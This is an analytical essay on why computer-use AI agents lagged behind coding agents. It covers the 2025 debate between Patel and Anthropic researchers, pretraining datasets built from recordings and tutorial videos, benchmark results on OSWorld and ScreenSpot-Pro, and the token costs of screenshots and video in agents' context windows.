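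The experiment's 20-step limit probably exaggerates somewhat how much using the screen hurts agents' performance, because a single command can do what takes many clicks. Anthropic's OSWorld result also improved when Claude had more steps. Still, a gap this large is hard to attribute to the limit alone, particularly on short functions.

The agent did much worse through the screen even though VSCode ran in a container that the researchers could reset and no website could block the agent. Two of the causes on Patel's list, bot detection and missing replayable environments, therefore can't have caused these failures directly. They could only have contributed earlier, by depriving the model of practice during training.

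Screen-only results improved quickly. Claude's score rose from 10.5% with the October 2024 model to 22.9% with the May 2025 model. Over the same period, the advantage from the extra tools shrank from 35.0 to 27.8 percentage points.

### The dispute in mid-2025

By this time researchers agreed that computer use was behind but disagreed about how long the lag would last. In *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (2025), Patel discussed the delay with two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning, and Trenton Bricken, who studies the inner workings of models. Douglas had expected agents to be a little better at computer use by then, but called the delay temporary.

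Patel suggested that computer use might be where language models were in 2007. Google researchers had already trained a simple language model on two trillion words or word fragments, but the techniques and computing power for something like ChatGPT were many years away. Douglas replied that nothing about computer use is fundamentally different from software engineering. He said models can take in a screen as tokens, mark where objects are in an image and reason about difficult ideas. The remaining difference, in his view, is that computer use is slightly harder to turn into tasks with automatic feedback. When Patel raised the number of tokens images need, Douglas said it was "not that bad".

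Douglas gave two further reasons, both about the AI companies rather than the technology. The first was that the companies are short of people and time, and coding was both very valuable and easier to make progress on, so it made sense to assign the next researcher to coding. Bricken likewise described many obvious improvements that nobody had time to make. Douglas's second reason was that researchers like to work on what they consider intelligent. He said they respect a model that beats them at AIME, a mathematics competition, but don't care whether it can build a better spreadsheet.

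These reasons fit METR's finding that computer use was at a lower level but improved at a similar rate, since a field that companies neglect at first would start late and then improve normally. They are also first-hand evidence of how one company set its priorities. But priorities can't be the whole explanation, because if coding was easier to make progress on, as Douglas acknowledges, there was a technical reason for it.

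When Patel asked for predictions, Douglas expected that by May 2026 an agent would be able to apply three effects in a row in Photoshop and that booking flights would be a solved problem. Douglas was more careful about taxes, saying an agent would probably be able to click through the tax software by then but nobody should trust it to get everything right. Douglas confidently predicted that agents would handle expense reports by the end of 2026, but said full tax returns would depend on whether someone at an AI company cared enough to train for them, which makes the tax prediction hard to prove wrong.

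In June 2025 Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, bet against them. The essay presents the two as forecasting that agents would do a person's taxes from start to finish by the end of 2026, which leaves out Douglas's condition. Patel, who stresses that he isn't an AI researcher, gave three reasons for expecting slower progress:

- Longer tasks need longer rollouts. An agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, and processing images along the way makes each attempt more expensive.
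- There is no large collection of multimodal computer-use data for pretraining. Patel quotes a comparison by the company Mechanize, which argues that all the text available in 1980 would have been nowhere near enough to train GPT-4.
- Even simple ideas take a long time to get working. By Patel's count, two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, although the basic idea was just to train a model on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers.

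Bot detection and building replayable environments, two of the four causes in Patel's 2026 essay, don't appear here. Patel also concedes that there may be ways around the missing data. Models might already learn a lot from text about how interfaces work, reinforcement learning might need less data than expected, or models might write millions of practice interfaces for themselves. But he had seen no public evidence that models had become less dependent on data.

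Patel thought computer use was in its "GPT 2 era", after the OpenAI language model from 2019. Since it took four years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4, he gave even odds that by 2028 an agent could do a small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week. The comparison is loose because it assumes that computer use would develop at the pace of language models, even though it could build on them. Patel also noted this advantage, along with growth in computing power and the number of researchers, and suggested that these might offset the difficulties.

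Others expected much faster progress on the benchmarks. In 2025, when the best OSWorld score was 42.5%, Epoch AI predicted that agents would exceed 85% by the end of the year. This was too optimistic, as agents did not pass the human baseline until 2026. A high OSWorld score would not have settled Patel's bet, because a week of tax work is far longer than any OSWorld task.

The computer scientist Yu Su held a view closer to Patel's. In *Computer Use*, Su (2025) compares the situation to Moravec's paradox, the observation that intelligence tests and board games are easier for computers than the perception and movement of a one-year-old child. In 1966, MIT researchers gave students a summer project to make a computer describe the objects in an image, and computers took about five decades to do this well. Su saw the same pattern in 2025, when AI reached gold-medal level at the International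 Mathematical Olympiad while computer-use agents completed 30% to 60% of mostly simple benchmark tasks. Many practical uses require a success rate of 95% or more.

The usual explanation of Moravec's paradox is that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine perception and far less time to develop abstract reasoning. This explanation applies poorly to office software, which people did not evolve to use. It fits agents' missed clicks on OSWorld better than their failures on WebArena, where they read text.

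Su's more specific reasons explain those failures better. Every website has its own rules and vocabulary. The same item may be called an "issue" in one program and a "ticket" in another, and some shops ask for an address before payment while others ask for it afterward. The screen shows only part of these rules, and the agent has to work out the rest. It also lacks information about the user's habits, such as which brands they buy, and about the unwritten procedures of a workplace. Su gives the example of Amazon's cloud services, which are so complicated that professionals train for months to use them. Code repositories have their own conventions too, but a coding agent can usually search the files to find them.

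Su also doubted that reinforcement learning alone would solve the problem. Companies were building more practice environments and better automatic scoring, and some people believed that an agent needed only these and a language model. Su questioned whether a model trained this way would cope with real websites very different from its practice environments, and whether it could keep learning new procedures without forgetting old ones. Results on WebArena and OSWorld couldn't show whether agents would cope with such websites, because those tests also took place mostly in controlled copies.

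## The shortage of pretraining data and attempts to fill it, 2025 and 2026

The first cause Patel lists is a shortage of multimodal pretraining data. Since 2025, several groups have tried to create the missing data, and their experiments give some idea of how much it helps.

### What the web records

A programmer's finished work is text, and so are most of the steps towards it. Public repositories contain source files, tests and a history of changes, including bug fixes. Mathematics textbooks and forums show solutions line by line. Learning to predict this material trains a model on the kind of output it will later have to produce. The Stack v2, a public collection of open-source code that the BigCode project released in 2024, has roughly 900 billion tokens after filtering.

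People who use other software leave much less behind. Someone who formats a report may publish it, but not a record of the clicks that went into it. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *ScaleCUA*, point out that people don't naturally archive such records online, and that the records go out of date as software changes. Researchers had recorded some themselves, but not many. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OPENCUA*, list eight earlier datasets of human demonstrations, which range from 598 to 15,283 tasks. All of them cover phones or websites, and none cover desktop programs.

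Ordinary web data lacks three kinds of information that an agent needs:

- **Where things are on the screen.** A help page may tell readers to open the File menu, but it doesn't give the menu's coordinates.
- **Which action someone took.** Like the Minecraft videos, screen recordings have no action labels.
- **How people recover from mistakes.** People who make tutorials usually cut out their wrong clicks, and researchers have often asked demonstrators for flawless runs.

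### Learning where to click

The missing screen positions were the easiest data to supply, because software can generate the examples. A program opens a web page and saves a screenshot and the page's element list, which includes the position of every button. A model that can process images then describes one of the buttons by its appearance, place or function, such as "the gear icon in the top right corner". The training example asks for the location of the described button in the screenshot, with the button's coordinates as the answer. A crowded screen can produce dozens of these examples without manual labeling.

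Liu and colleagues needed as many different screens as possible. They first let models such as GPT-4o explore the software, but the models' actions weren't varied enough. A much simpler program that picked actions at random and worked down through the menus reached far more screens. The researchers collected over 2 million screenshots and turned them into 17.1 million grounding examples, which label positions on the screen. The dataset has only about 4,000 trajectories in which a person pursued a definite goal, which shows how much easier it is to produce position labels than demonstrations.

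The method depends on a good element list. Lists for desktop programs often have gaps, and Apple's mobile systems restrict access to theirs. In those cases, Liu and colleagues used another model to estimate the elements' positions from the picture, which introduced some errors.

ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark from early 2025, tests grounding on high-resolution screenshots of professional software, such as engineering design and video editing tools. The buttons are small and the screens are crowded. The 2024 and 2025 scores below come from Liu and colleagues, and the 2026 scores come from OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

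| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro score |
|---|---|
| SeeClick (2024) | 1.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 17.1% |
| OS-Atlas-7B (2024) | 18.9% |
| Operator (January 2025) | 36.6% |
| ScaleCUA-32B (2025) | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 76.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | 87.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 92.7% |

Early models were much better at finding text than icons, as one would expect of models that had learned mostly from text. In programming software, Operator found 50.0% of the targets with text on them and 19.3% of the icons. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, poor grounding could no longer explain much of an agent's failure, at least on single clicks with a clear description.

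Better grounding alone doesn't produce a good agent. On two grounding tests, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion weights, matched or beat two of the smaller agents that Wang and colleagues trained. But it completed at most 3.9% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of OSWorld. The two smaller agents, which had learned from recordings of people carrying out whole tasks, completed about 20% and 23%.

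### Recording people at work

Wang and colleagues called their collection of recordings AgentNet. The public version has 22,625 tasks, of which about 12,000 were on Windows and 5,000 each on macOS and Ubuntu Linux. The average task took 18.6 steps, so the set has about 420,000 actions.

Annotators installed a recording program on their own computers and worked normally while it saved screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree. They chose from a list of about 200 applications and websites. The researchers asked for tasks with more than 15 steps, rejected any with fewer than five, and had people check every recording.

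These recordings needed a lot of cleaning, since one task can produce thousands of tiny mouse movements and keypresses. A program merged consecutive keypresses into typed text and small scrolls into larger ones, and kept only the start and end of each mouse movement. It then matched every action with a screenshot from just before it. For clicks, it used a screenshot from before the mouse began to move, because by the moment of the click the pointer is already on the button and shows where to click.

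Even after this cleaning, the recordings alone were of little use for training. Wang and colleagues trained an older Qwen model on about 27,000 trajectories, somewhat more than they later released, and it completed 4.4% of OSWorld's tasks. They then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write out the reasoning for every step, including what the previous action had changed and what to do next. Training on about the same number of trajectories with this reasoning, along with a few other changes, produced a score of 18.5%. The recorded actions were the same in both cases, so much of the improvement came from the reasoning Claude added.

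The reasoning also let the researchers use demonstrations that contained mistakes. Claude compared the screens before and after each action and flagged actions that were wrong or unnecessary. The model didn't learn to imitate those actions, but the reasoning for later steps could mention what had gone wrong and how to correct it.

This fills only part of the gap, because people and models make different mistakes. A person might open the wrong menu but is unlikely to imagine an input field that isn't there. Wang and colleagues found that agents still often failed to notice their own errors or repeated the same actions in a loop. Raising the step limit from 50 to 100 improved their best agent's score by only 0.7 percentage points, and Claude 4 Sonnet's score fell from 43.9% to 41.5%. An agent probably has to practise on its own mistakes to learn how to recover from them, and recordings of people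 can't provide that practice.

Training on more recordings improved the results. With 7,000 recordings from Ubuntu, the system OSWorld runs on, the Qwen model completed 9.8% of the tasks. It reached 18.5% when the researchers added 3,000 more from Ubuntu and 17,000 from Windows and macOS. In separate tests, increasing only the Windows and macOS recordings from 3,000 to 14,000 more than doubled the average score across three benchmarks. Skills learned on one operating system therefore carry over to others, so developers don't need a separate large collection for each.

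The best agent from this project, OpenCUA-32B, was trained on about 41,000 demonstrations, far fewer than the millions that the DeepMind agent had used in 2022. It completed 34.8% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, compared with 31.4% for the model behind OpenAI's Operator.

A comparison of OpenCUA-32B with ScaleCUA-32B also suggests that demonstrations matter more than extra grounding data. Both agents started from the same Alibaba model. ScaleCUA-32B had much more grounding data and scored slightly higher on ScreenSpot-Pro, at 59.2% against 55.3%. But it had far fewer human demonstrations, and with 50 steps it completed 17.7% of OSWorld's tasks, while OpenCUA-32B completed 34.1%. The projects also differed in other ways, such as the reasoning they added, so the number of demonstrations probably isn't the only reason for the gap.

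### Recovering actions from tutorial videos

People have already recorded millions of software tutorials and put them on YouTube. In *VideoAgentTrek*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) turned some of these into trajectories with inverse dynamics models, the technique Baker and colleagues had used for Minecraft. Their system works in six steps:

1. **Collection.** The researchers search YouTube for phrases such as "Excel tutorial". If at least 80% of the videos they sample from a channel are suitable, they take the entire channel. This gave them 55,000 videos, or about 10,000 hours.
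2. **Filtering.** A small image-recognition model looks for the mouse pointer in one or two frames per second. The system keeps stretches of at least six seconds in which the pointer appears in at least 80% of the frames. This removes slides and shots of the presenter, and left 7,377 hours.
3. **Action detection.** A second model watches the video and lists every action with its type, start and end, for example a click between 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. The researchers trained it on 154 hours of recordings made with OpenCUA's tools, in which a log shows when each action really happened.
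4. **Parameter recovery.** A third model examines the frames around each action and fills in the details, such as the coordinates of a click or the text someone typed.
5. **Explanation.** GPT-5 receives the action, the screens before and after it and the narration from around that time. It writes a short note on what the person was trying to do.
6. **Training.** The agent, a version of Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion weights, trains on the resulting trajectories and a few grounding examples. It then trains on 8 billion tokens of human demonstrations.

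Lu and colleagues processed 39,000 videos this way and obtained 1.52 million steps, or about 26 billion tokens. That is about 0.2% of the roughly 15 trillion tokens of text that Meta used for its Llama 3 models in 2024. Even this percentage overstates the video data's relative size, because most of the roughly 17,000 tokens per step must be images, and the agent learns to predict only the text that goes with them.

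The recovered actions contain many errors. On recordings with a log, the detection model found 70% of the actions, and 88% of the actions it reported were real. It found 80% of scrolls but only 8% of single keypresses. When people checked 500 recovered actions from tutorials the system hadn't seen, they accepted 66% overall but just over a third of the keypresses and drags. Many keypresses in office software, unlike most in Minecraft, don't visibly change the screen, so tutorials are a poor source for teaching agents keyboard shortcuts.

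The imperfect data still helped. Before this training, the Qwen model completed 4.5% of OSWorld's tasks. Human demonstrations alone brought it to 9.3% on OSWorld-Verified, and video followed by demonstrations brought it to 15.8%. Adding video therefore gained about 24 of the test's 369 tasks. Lu and colleagues also report that only the agent trained on video benefited from a higher step limit, and suggest that long tutorials teach it to keep going after a failure. But that benefit was about six tasks, too few to support much of a conclusion.

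Xiong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Video2GUI*, worked on a much larger scale. They used one model to filter 500 million YouTube videos by title and description, which left about 20 million that seemed relevant. Another model scored the first minute of each, which cut the set to 4.16 million videos totalling about 300,000 hours. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then extracted the tasks and actions without a specialised inverse dynamics model. The dataset, WildGUI, has 12.7 million trajectories from over 1,500 applications and websites.

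The researchers trained a small model from Xiaomi on about 200 billion tokens of this data, then on existing public datasets. Compared with training on the public datasets alone, adding WildGUI raised the score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 49.3% to 56.9% and on AndroidWorld, which has phone tasks, from 23.3% to 31.9%. On OSWorld the score rose only from 10.4% to 12.3%. Xiong and colleagues used nearly eight times as many tokens as Lu and colleagues for a smaller gain on desktop tasks. The difference is hard to explain because the two projects trained different models, but the result doesn't suggest that more tutorials alone would have closed the gap.

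| Dataset | Source | Size | OSWorld score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentNet | People recording their own work | 22,625 tasks in the public version | 9.8% with 7,000 trajectories, 18.5% with 27,000 |
| VideoAgentTrek | 39,000 tutorial videos | 1.52 million steps | 9.3% without it, 15.8% with it |
| WildGUI | 4.16 million tutorial videos | 12.7 million trajectories | 10.4% without it, 12.3% with it |

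Some later work concentrates on data quality. In *T2T Technical Report*, Xie, Fei and colleagues (2026) remove tutorials that mark buttons with bright boxes or arrows, because a model trained on them may learn to look for those marks. Like Wang and colleagues, they also search for a frame in which the pointer isn't on the target. If the button isn't visible in that frame, they discard the guessed coordinates and use the frame to teach the agent that a target can be absent. Their pipeline produced over a million training examples, and an agent trained on some of them improved on several tests of grounding and individual steps, which are easier than completing a whole task.

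Researchers can also get more training examples from the recordings they already have. *Scaling GUI Agents with Visual State Transitions* (2026) describes three exercises based on the same trajectory. In the usual one, the model sees the current screen and predicts the next action. In the other two, it either infers the action that connects two consecutive screens or predicts the second screen from the first and the action. A trajectory with N steps gives N examples of the usual exercise and N − 1 of each of the others, or 3N − 2 in total. For an average AgentNet task, that is about 54 examples instead of 19. The additional examples can teach a model how software responds, but they don't add new tasks or programs.

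### How much of the lag the missing data explains

If a lack of data were the main obstacle, more data should keep producing large improvements. Liu and colleagues trained models on different fractions of their dataset and found that scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. Improvement had mostly levelled off by 75% of the dataset, although performance on web tasks kept rising almost linearly.

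This levelling off is weaker evidence against the data explanation than it may seem. On a logarithmic curve, every doubling of the data adds the same number of points. Going from 25% to 50% of a dataset is a full doubling, but going from 75% to 100% is only about 0.4 of a doubling, so the last quarter should add little even if data still helps. However, developers on such a curve have to multiply their data to keep improving, because adding a few thousand recordings at a time will help little.

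In VideoAgentTrek, training on half of the video data raised the agent's score from 9.3% to 13.3%, and adding the other half raised it to 15.7%. If each further doubling of the data also added 2.4 points, the agent would need about 24 more doublings to reach the human baseline of 72.36%. That is over ten million times as much video, far more than exists. This extrapolation relies on a few results from one small model and could be badly wrong, but tutorial videos alone would be enough only if it were wrong by an enormous factor. Agents did pass the human baseline in 2026, so something other than tutorial videos must have contributed a great deal.

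Training on more computer-use data can also make a model worse at other things. As Liu and colleagues raised the share of general multimodal data, such as questions about photographs and charts, scores on computer-use tests gradually fell and scores on general tests improved. They used a higher share for larger models, up to 75% for the largest, reasoning that larger models can remember more. *UI-Oceanus* (2026) describes a similar compromise, with 20% general data to keep the model from forgetting its existing abilities.

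Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that general data, including text about mathematics and following instructions, improved their agents overall. The disagreement may come from differences in the tests or the data mixtures. Small models also have less capacity to learn many things at once, so the trade-off may matter less for the leading companies' much larger models. It is unlikely to be the main reason those companies fell behind on computer use.

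The strongest reason to doubt the data explanation is that text may already teach a model much of what it needs. The web has many software manuals, help pages and forum answers that explain which menu to open and which option to choose. OSWorld took many of its tasks from such sources. A model that has read this material may know how to do a task and lack only the ability to carry it out on the screen.

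Liu and colleagues' experiments offer some support for this. With a limit of 50 steps, GPT-4o alone completed 10.1% of OSWorld's tasks, and their own 7-billion-parameter model completed 15.0%. When GPT-4o chose the actions and the smaller model only located where to click, the pair completed 28.1%. On AndroidWorld the pair completed 48.3%, while neither model reached 30% alone. GPT-4o could evidently plan many tasks that it failed alone because of poor grounding.

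The reasoning that Claude wrote for AgentNet supports the same conclusion, as does the small number of demonstrations that OpenCUA-32B needed. But GPT-4o and Claude didn't learn from text alone. Both can process images, and their developers may have trained them on screenshots. The pair's 28.1% is also far below the human baseline, so knowing the procedure and finding the button aren't enough. GPT-4's failures on WebArena, where it read the pages as text, had already suggested this.

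Standard Intelligence, a startup in San Francisco, built a computer-use model without starting from a language model. *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, published in February 2026, describes the company's model, FDM-1, which takes continuous video as input. The company paid contractors to record 40,000 hours of computer use, trained an inverse dynamics model on the recordings and used that model to label 11 million hours of screen video. It then trained FDM-1 on part of the labelled video. In the company's demonstrations, FDM-1 shapes a gear in a 3D modelling program and finds a bug in a mock banking app.

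In Standard Intelligence's tests, the automatically labelled video taught mouse control better than the contractors' recordings. It worked less well for typing and understanding words, which the company attributes to errors in the labels. FDM-1 shows that a model can learn a good deal about operating software from video. But the training data also included about 1.25 trillion tokens of transcripts, so it doesn't show that language is unnecessary. The announcement gives no OSWorld score, which makes it hard to compare FDM-1 with agents that start from a language model.

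None of the published experiments tests Patel's explanation at full scale. Nearly all of them add computer-use data to a fairly small model that has already finished its general pretraining. Only the largest AI companies could include trillions of tokens of screen recordings from the start of pretraining and measure the difference, and they publish very little about their training. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra's abilities to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and mentions targeted training for professional environments. It doesn't disclose how many demonstrations or hours of video it used, or whether the rise on ScreenSpot-Pro from 76.9% to 92.7% came from new data, a better model or more practice.

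OpenAI has been somewhat more open about the tasks it wants to add. *Advancing computer use with Ironclad*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, describes working directly with a small number of software makers to turn difficult professional work into tasks for training and testing its models. The first partner, Ironclad, makes software for managing contracts. A model can practise on such tasks and learn from its own mistakes, which tutorial videos don't allow. Recordings are still scarce for researchers outside these companies. In November 2026, Xie and colleagues called the supply of high-quality trajectories "a central bottleneck".

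## Video, screenshots and the context window, 2025 and 2026

The second cause Patel lists is that video fills the context window far faster than text. A footnote in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* puts one hour of video at about a million tokens, which is the entire context window of many current models. That figure is about right, but most computer-use agents receive separate screenshots rather than video, and the harness can discard the old ones.

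### The cost of an hour of video

A million tokens per hour is about 280 per second. *Video understanding*, Google's guide for Gemini developers, gives similar numbers. By default, Gemini samples one frame per second of video. Each frame uses 66 tokens at low resolution or 258 at high resolution, and the sound adds 32 tokens per second. With timestamps and other data, the total is roughly 100 tokens per second at low resolution or 300 at high resolution. A million-token window can therefore hold about three hours of low-resolution video or one hour of high-resolution video, so Patel's figure fits the high-resolution setting.

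Text is much more compact than video. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so the transcript of an hour-long tutorial is about 12,000 tokens. High-resolution video of the same tutorial takes about 90 times as many.

One frame per second also misses a lot of movement. Ordinary video has about 30 frames per second, and the cost of the pictures rises in proportion:

| Input | Tokens per second | Time to fill a million-token window |
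|---|---|---|
| 1 low-resolution frame per second, with sound | about 100 | about 3 hours |
| 1 high-resolution frame per second, with sound | about 300 | about 1 hour |
| 30 frames per second at 66 tokens each | 1,980 | 8 minutes |
| 30 frames per second at 258 tokens each | 7,740 | 2 minutes |
| 30 frames per second at 1,560 tokens each | 46,800 | 21 seconds |

The last row is based on the number of tokens some of Anthropic's models use for a full-screen image. Tokens from different companies don't hold the same amount of detail, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, an agent that watched its screen continuously, in enough detail to read small text, would fill its context window almost immediately.

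### The cost of screenshots

Anthropic's *Vision* explains how Claude turns a picture into tokens. It divides the picture into blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, and each block costs one token. For a picture w pixels wide and h pixels high, with both divisions rounded up, the cost is:

tokens = ⌈w / 28⌉ × ⌈h / 28⌉

On Claude 4.7 and later models, a standard 1920 by 1080 screenshot is divided into 69 by 39 blocks and takes up 2,691 tokens. Older models can't process an image that large, so the system first shrinks it to 1456 by 819 pixels, which uses 1,560 tokens. OpenAI uses a similar method with blocks of 32 by 32 pixels. According to its *Image cost calculator*, a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image uses 1,229 tokens.

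Developers can save tokens by shrinking screenshots further, but this is risky for computer use. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* recommends the reduced setting only for tasks that don't need the original resolution or precise coordinates, and an agent that clicks on small buttons may need both. About 1,500 tokens is therefore a reasonable estimate for a moderately shrunk screenshot, but a low one for a full-size screenshot on the newest models.

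An agent that takes 318 screenshots, a figure from OSWorld 2.0, a 2026 successor to OSWorld with longer tasks, would use 477,000 tokens on them at 1,500 tokens each. That is about half of a million-token window, but more than twice the capacity of a 200,000-token window. Anthropic also limits each request to 600 images, or 100 for models with the smaller window. A total of 477,000 tokens isn't unusual for a coding agent either, since Cursor's rollouts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

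The larger cost comes from rereading. In the simplest harness, the model receives the whole history again at every step. It processes one screenshot at the first step, two at the second and 318 at the last. For N steps and s tokens per screenshot, the total is:

s × (1 + 2 + … + N) = s × N(N + 1) / 2

If the harness resends every earlier screenshot at each step, a 318-step task at 1,500 tokens per screenshot uses about 76 million input tokens. Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the total. If the harness keeps only the three latest screenshots, the total falls to about 1.4 million and grows in proportion to the length of the task. At $4 per million tokens, Anthropic's input price for Claude Opus 5.5, the screenshots would cost about $304 with the full history and $6 with the last three, before any discounts.

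Reinforcement learning multiplies these amounts because it needs many attempts. A thousand attempts at this task would process 76 billion tokens with the full history and 1.4 billion with the last three screenshots. Screenshots can therefore make training on long tasks compute-intensive, which supports a weaker version of Patel's claim.

Context limits can't explain the low scores of 2024, though. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 14.9% of OSWorld's tasks, it had a limit of 15 steps, so its screenshots came to roughly 22,500 tokens. With 50 steps they came to about 75,000, which still left most of its 200,000-token context window empty.

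### Shortening the history

Developers have three main ways to reduce the cost of a long history: dropping old screenshots, summarising them and caching them.

The simplest method is dropping, in which the harness deletes all but the latest few screenshots and usually keeps the text of the agent's earlier actions, which takes little space. The agent then loses anything it saw but didn't write down. For example, an agent comparing prices in ten shops has to reopen the first shop's page if it didn't note the price.

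Agents can do well with very little visual history. *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent on OSWorld that received only the current screenshot. Using GPT-5-mini, it completed 41.0% of the tasks, close to the best mid-2025 score of 42.5%. *Video-as-Experience* (Sun, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) kept five steps of history, and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 61.69%. Neither paper directly compared longer and shorter histories, so more screenshots might have raised these scores.

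Summarising replaces old steps with a short account written by the agent or a second model. The summary keeps the facts that seemed important at the time, but it can lose a detail that matters only later, such as the exact wording of an error message. Writing it also takes another model call.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much an agent loses when its context keeps text but not screenshots. They gave an agent short demonstrations from video tutorials, and it completed 50.3% of the 211 OSWorld tasks for which they had found a relevant video. When they removed the screenshots and kept the written goals and actions, it completed 45.6%, or about ten fewer tasks. The screenshots came from someone else's demonstrations, so the loss could be larger or smaller for screenshots from an agent's own history.

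Caching reduces computation without removing anything from the context. As a model reads, it computes intermediate results for each token, and the server can save these instead of recomputing them at the next step. In the example with 318 screenshots, the server would process 477,000 tokens in total instead of 76 million. Later steps would still be somewhat slower, because the model has to use the saved results whenever it reads or writes a new token.

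The saved results also take up memory, which Patel puts at 320 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024. At that rate, 477,000 tokens would need about 153 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on a standard Nvidia H100 processor. Developers have found ways to compress the saved results, but caching doesn't free up space in the context window.

Deleting old screenshots also interferes with caching. The cached results for a token depend on everything before it, so they are valid only while the earlier history stays the same. If the harness deletes the oldest screenshot at every step, the server has to reprocess everything after the deletion each time. Deleting screenshots in large, infrequent batches avoids most of this work.

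### Extra steps and slow agents

Long histories also make agents slow. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) timed Agent S2, a leading open-source agent, on 37 of OSWorld's tasks. The agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which should take a person less than 30 seconds. Creating a user account with access to a single folder took 50 steps and more than 40 minutes.

The agent called GPT-4.1 to plan each step and judge whether the previous one had worked. These calls took 75% to 94% of the total time, while taking screenshots and carrying out the actions took only a few percent. Each call included the history of all earlier steps, and steps late in a task could take three times as long as those at the beginning. Abhyankar and colleagues didn't test a shorter history, and the history contained the agent's written plans and judgements as well as its screenshots, so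 the screenshots may be responsible for only part of the slowdown.

Replacing pixels with text doesn't always help. When the researchers added the accessibility tree, producing it took between 3 and 26 seconds at each step, and it could add thousands of tokens to every request. Both problems were worst in office programs, whose trees can have thousands of entries. With the tree, the agent took 50 steps instead of 21 on a task in LibreOffice Writer, but 17 instead of 49 on one in GIMP. These are single tasks, so they show only that the input requiring fewer steps depends on the program.

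Two graduate students worked out an efficient sequence of actions for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks. The leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. If the full history is sent to the model at every step without caching, the number of tokens grows with the square of the number of steps, so the extra steps would make a run about two to seven times as expensive.

Abhyankar and colleagues also scored agents on efficiency. An agent that succeeds in twice the necessary number of steps gets half the credit for that task. This lowered the score of Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 from 41.4% to 28.2%, and to 17.4% when the comparison was with a person who looks at the screen only when necessary.

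People often take several actions after one look at the screen, such as clicking a cell, typing a formula and filling in the column. The students' solutions for spreadsheet tasks needed an average of 13.6 actions but only 5.9 looks at the screen. For a task of that length, taking a screenshot only when necessary would reduce the full-history total by about 80%. Anthropic now lets Claude request several actions at once, and the harness can return a short "OK" for most of them and a screenshot only at the end.

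### FDM-1

Standard Intelligence took the opposite approach and reduced the number of tokens video uses, so that a model can process it continuously. The company estimates that ordinary models use a million tokens on one minute of video at 30 frames per second, or about 560 per frame. It reports that its own model, FDM-1, fits an average of 1 hour and 40 minutes into a million tokens. That is between five and six tokens per frame, or 600,000 per hour, which is less than Patel's figure even though FDM-1 receives every frame.

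The saving comes from the encoder, the part of the model that turns frames into tokens. Most encoders give every frame the same number of tokens, which works badly for screen recordings because the amount of new information varies so much between frames. The encoder either wastes tokens when a pointer crosses an empty desktop or loses detail when the user scrolls through a contract.

The company trained its encoder to avoid this compromise. It describes the method only briefly, as a masked compression objective similar to V-JEPA, in which a model learns by predicting hidden parts of a video. To test whether the compressed video still contained readable text, the company trained models to transcribe it. A model using the new encoder learned to do this about 100 times faster than one using a basic image encoder. The basic encoder was easy to beat, but the result suggests that text survives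 the compression.

Longer video also helps with labelling actions. The inverse dynamics model for Minecraft processed only about six seconds of video at a time, whereas Standard Intelligence's can process minutes. It starts with every action blank, fills in its most confident predictions first and uses them to infer the rest. For example, once it has identified a paste, it can infer when the person copied the text.

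FDM-1 itself receives the frames and actions so far and predicts the next action. It presses and releases keys, scrolls and moves the pointer a small distance at a time. For each movement, it predicts the horizontal and vertical distances separately, choosing from 49 ranges that are narrow for small movements and wide for large ones. It also predicts the location of the next click, which helps it move the pointer accurately. It doesn't write out reasoning first, so it can respond quickly. On the company's test machines, the round trip from screen capture to action takes 11 milliseconds, compared with about 150 for agents that used OpenAI's Universe over the internet.

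After training on less than an hour of driving data, FDM-1 used the arrow keys to steer a real car around a block in San Francisco. Before that training, its predictions of whether the driver would press left, right or no key were correct 50% of the time, significantly better than those of a version that hadn't trained on screen recordings. For the gear demonstration, the company used virtual machines that can branch from a saved state, so the video may not show a single uninterrupted attempt.

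Standard Intelligence's tests cover typing, memory, pointing, operating interface elements and 3D modelling. They don't show whether FDM-1 completes ordinary office tasks more often than an agent that uses screenshots. The company also doesn't compare a version with an hour of video context to one with a minute. Without that comparison, it is hard to know whether the long context improves the model's performance.

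### Watching tutorials during a task

VideoAgentTrek and similar projects used tutorials to train agents. Liu and colleagues instead gave them to an agent while it worked, without changing its weights. The method has four steps:

1. The agent turns its task into a search query, and the system retrieves YouTube videos shorter than ten minutes. Models check each video's title, description, transcript and a sample of ten frames to see whether it is relevant.
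2. A model that can process images compares frames from before and after each change on the screen and infers what the person did. Another model removes irrelevant actions.
3. The system cuts the video into short demonstrations and gives each one a goal, such as finding every occurrence of a word in a spreadsheet.
4. Before each action, the agent chooses the most useful demonstration, or none, and adds it to its context.

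On the 211 OSWorld tasks with a relevant video, the success rate rose from 46.8% to 50.3%, a gain of about seven tasks. Across all OSWorld tasks, it rose from 41.0% to 43.1%. The improvement was larger on WebArena, from 47.3% to 51.5%, and largest on WebArena's copy of GitLab, from 33.9% to 44.1%. WebArena was an easier test in one respect, because other researchers had recorded the videos specifically to teach the skills it requires.

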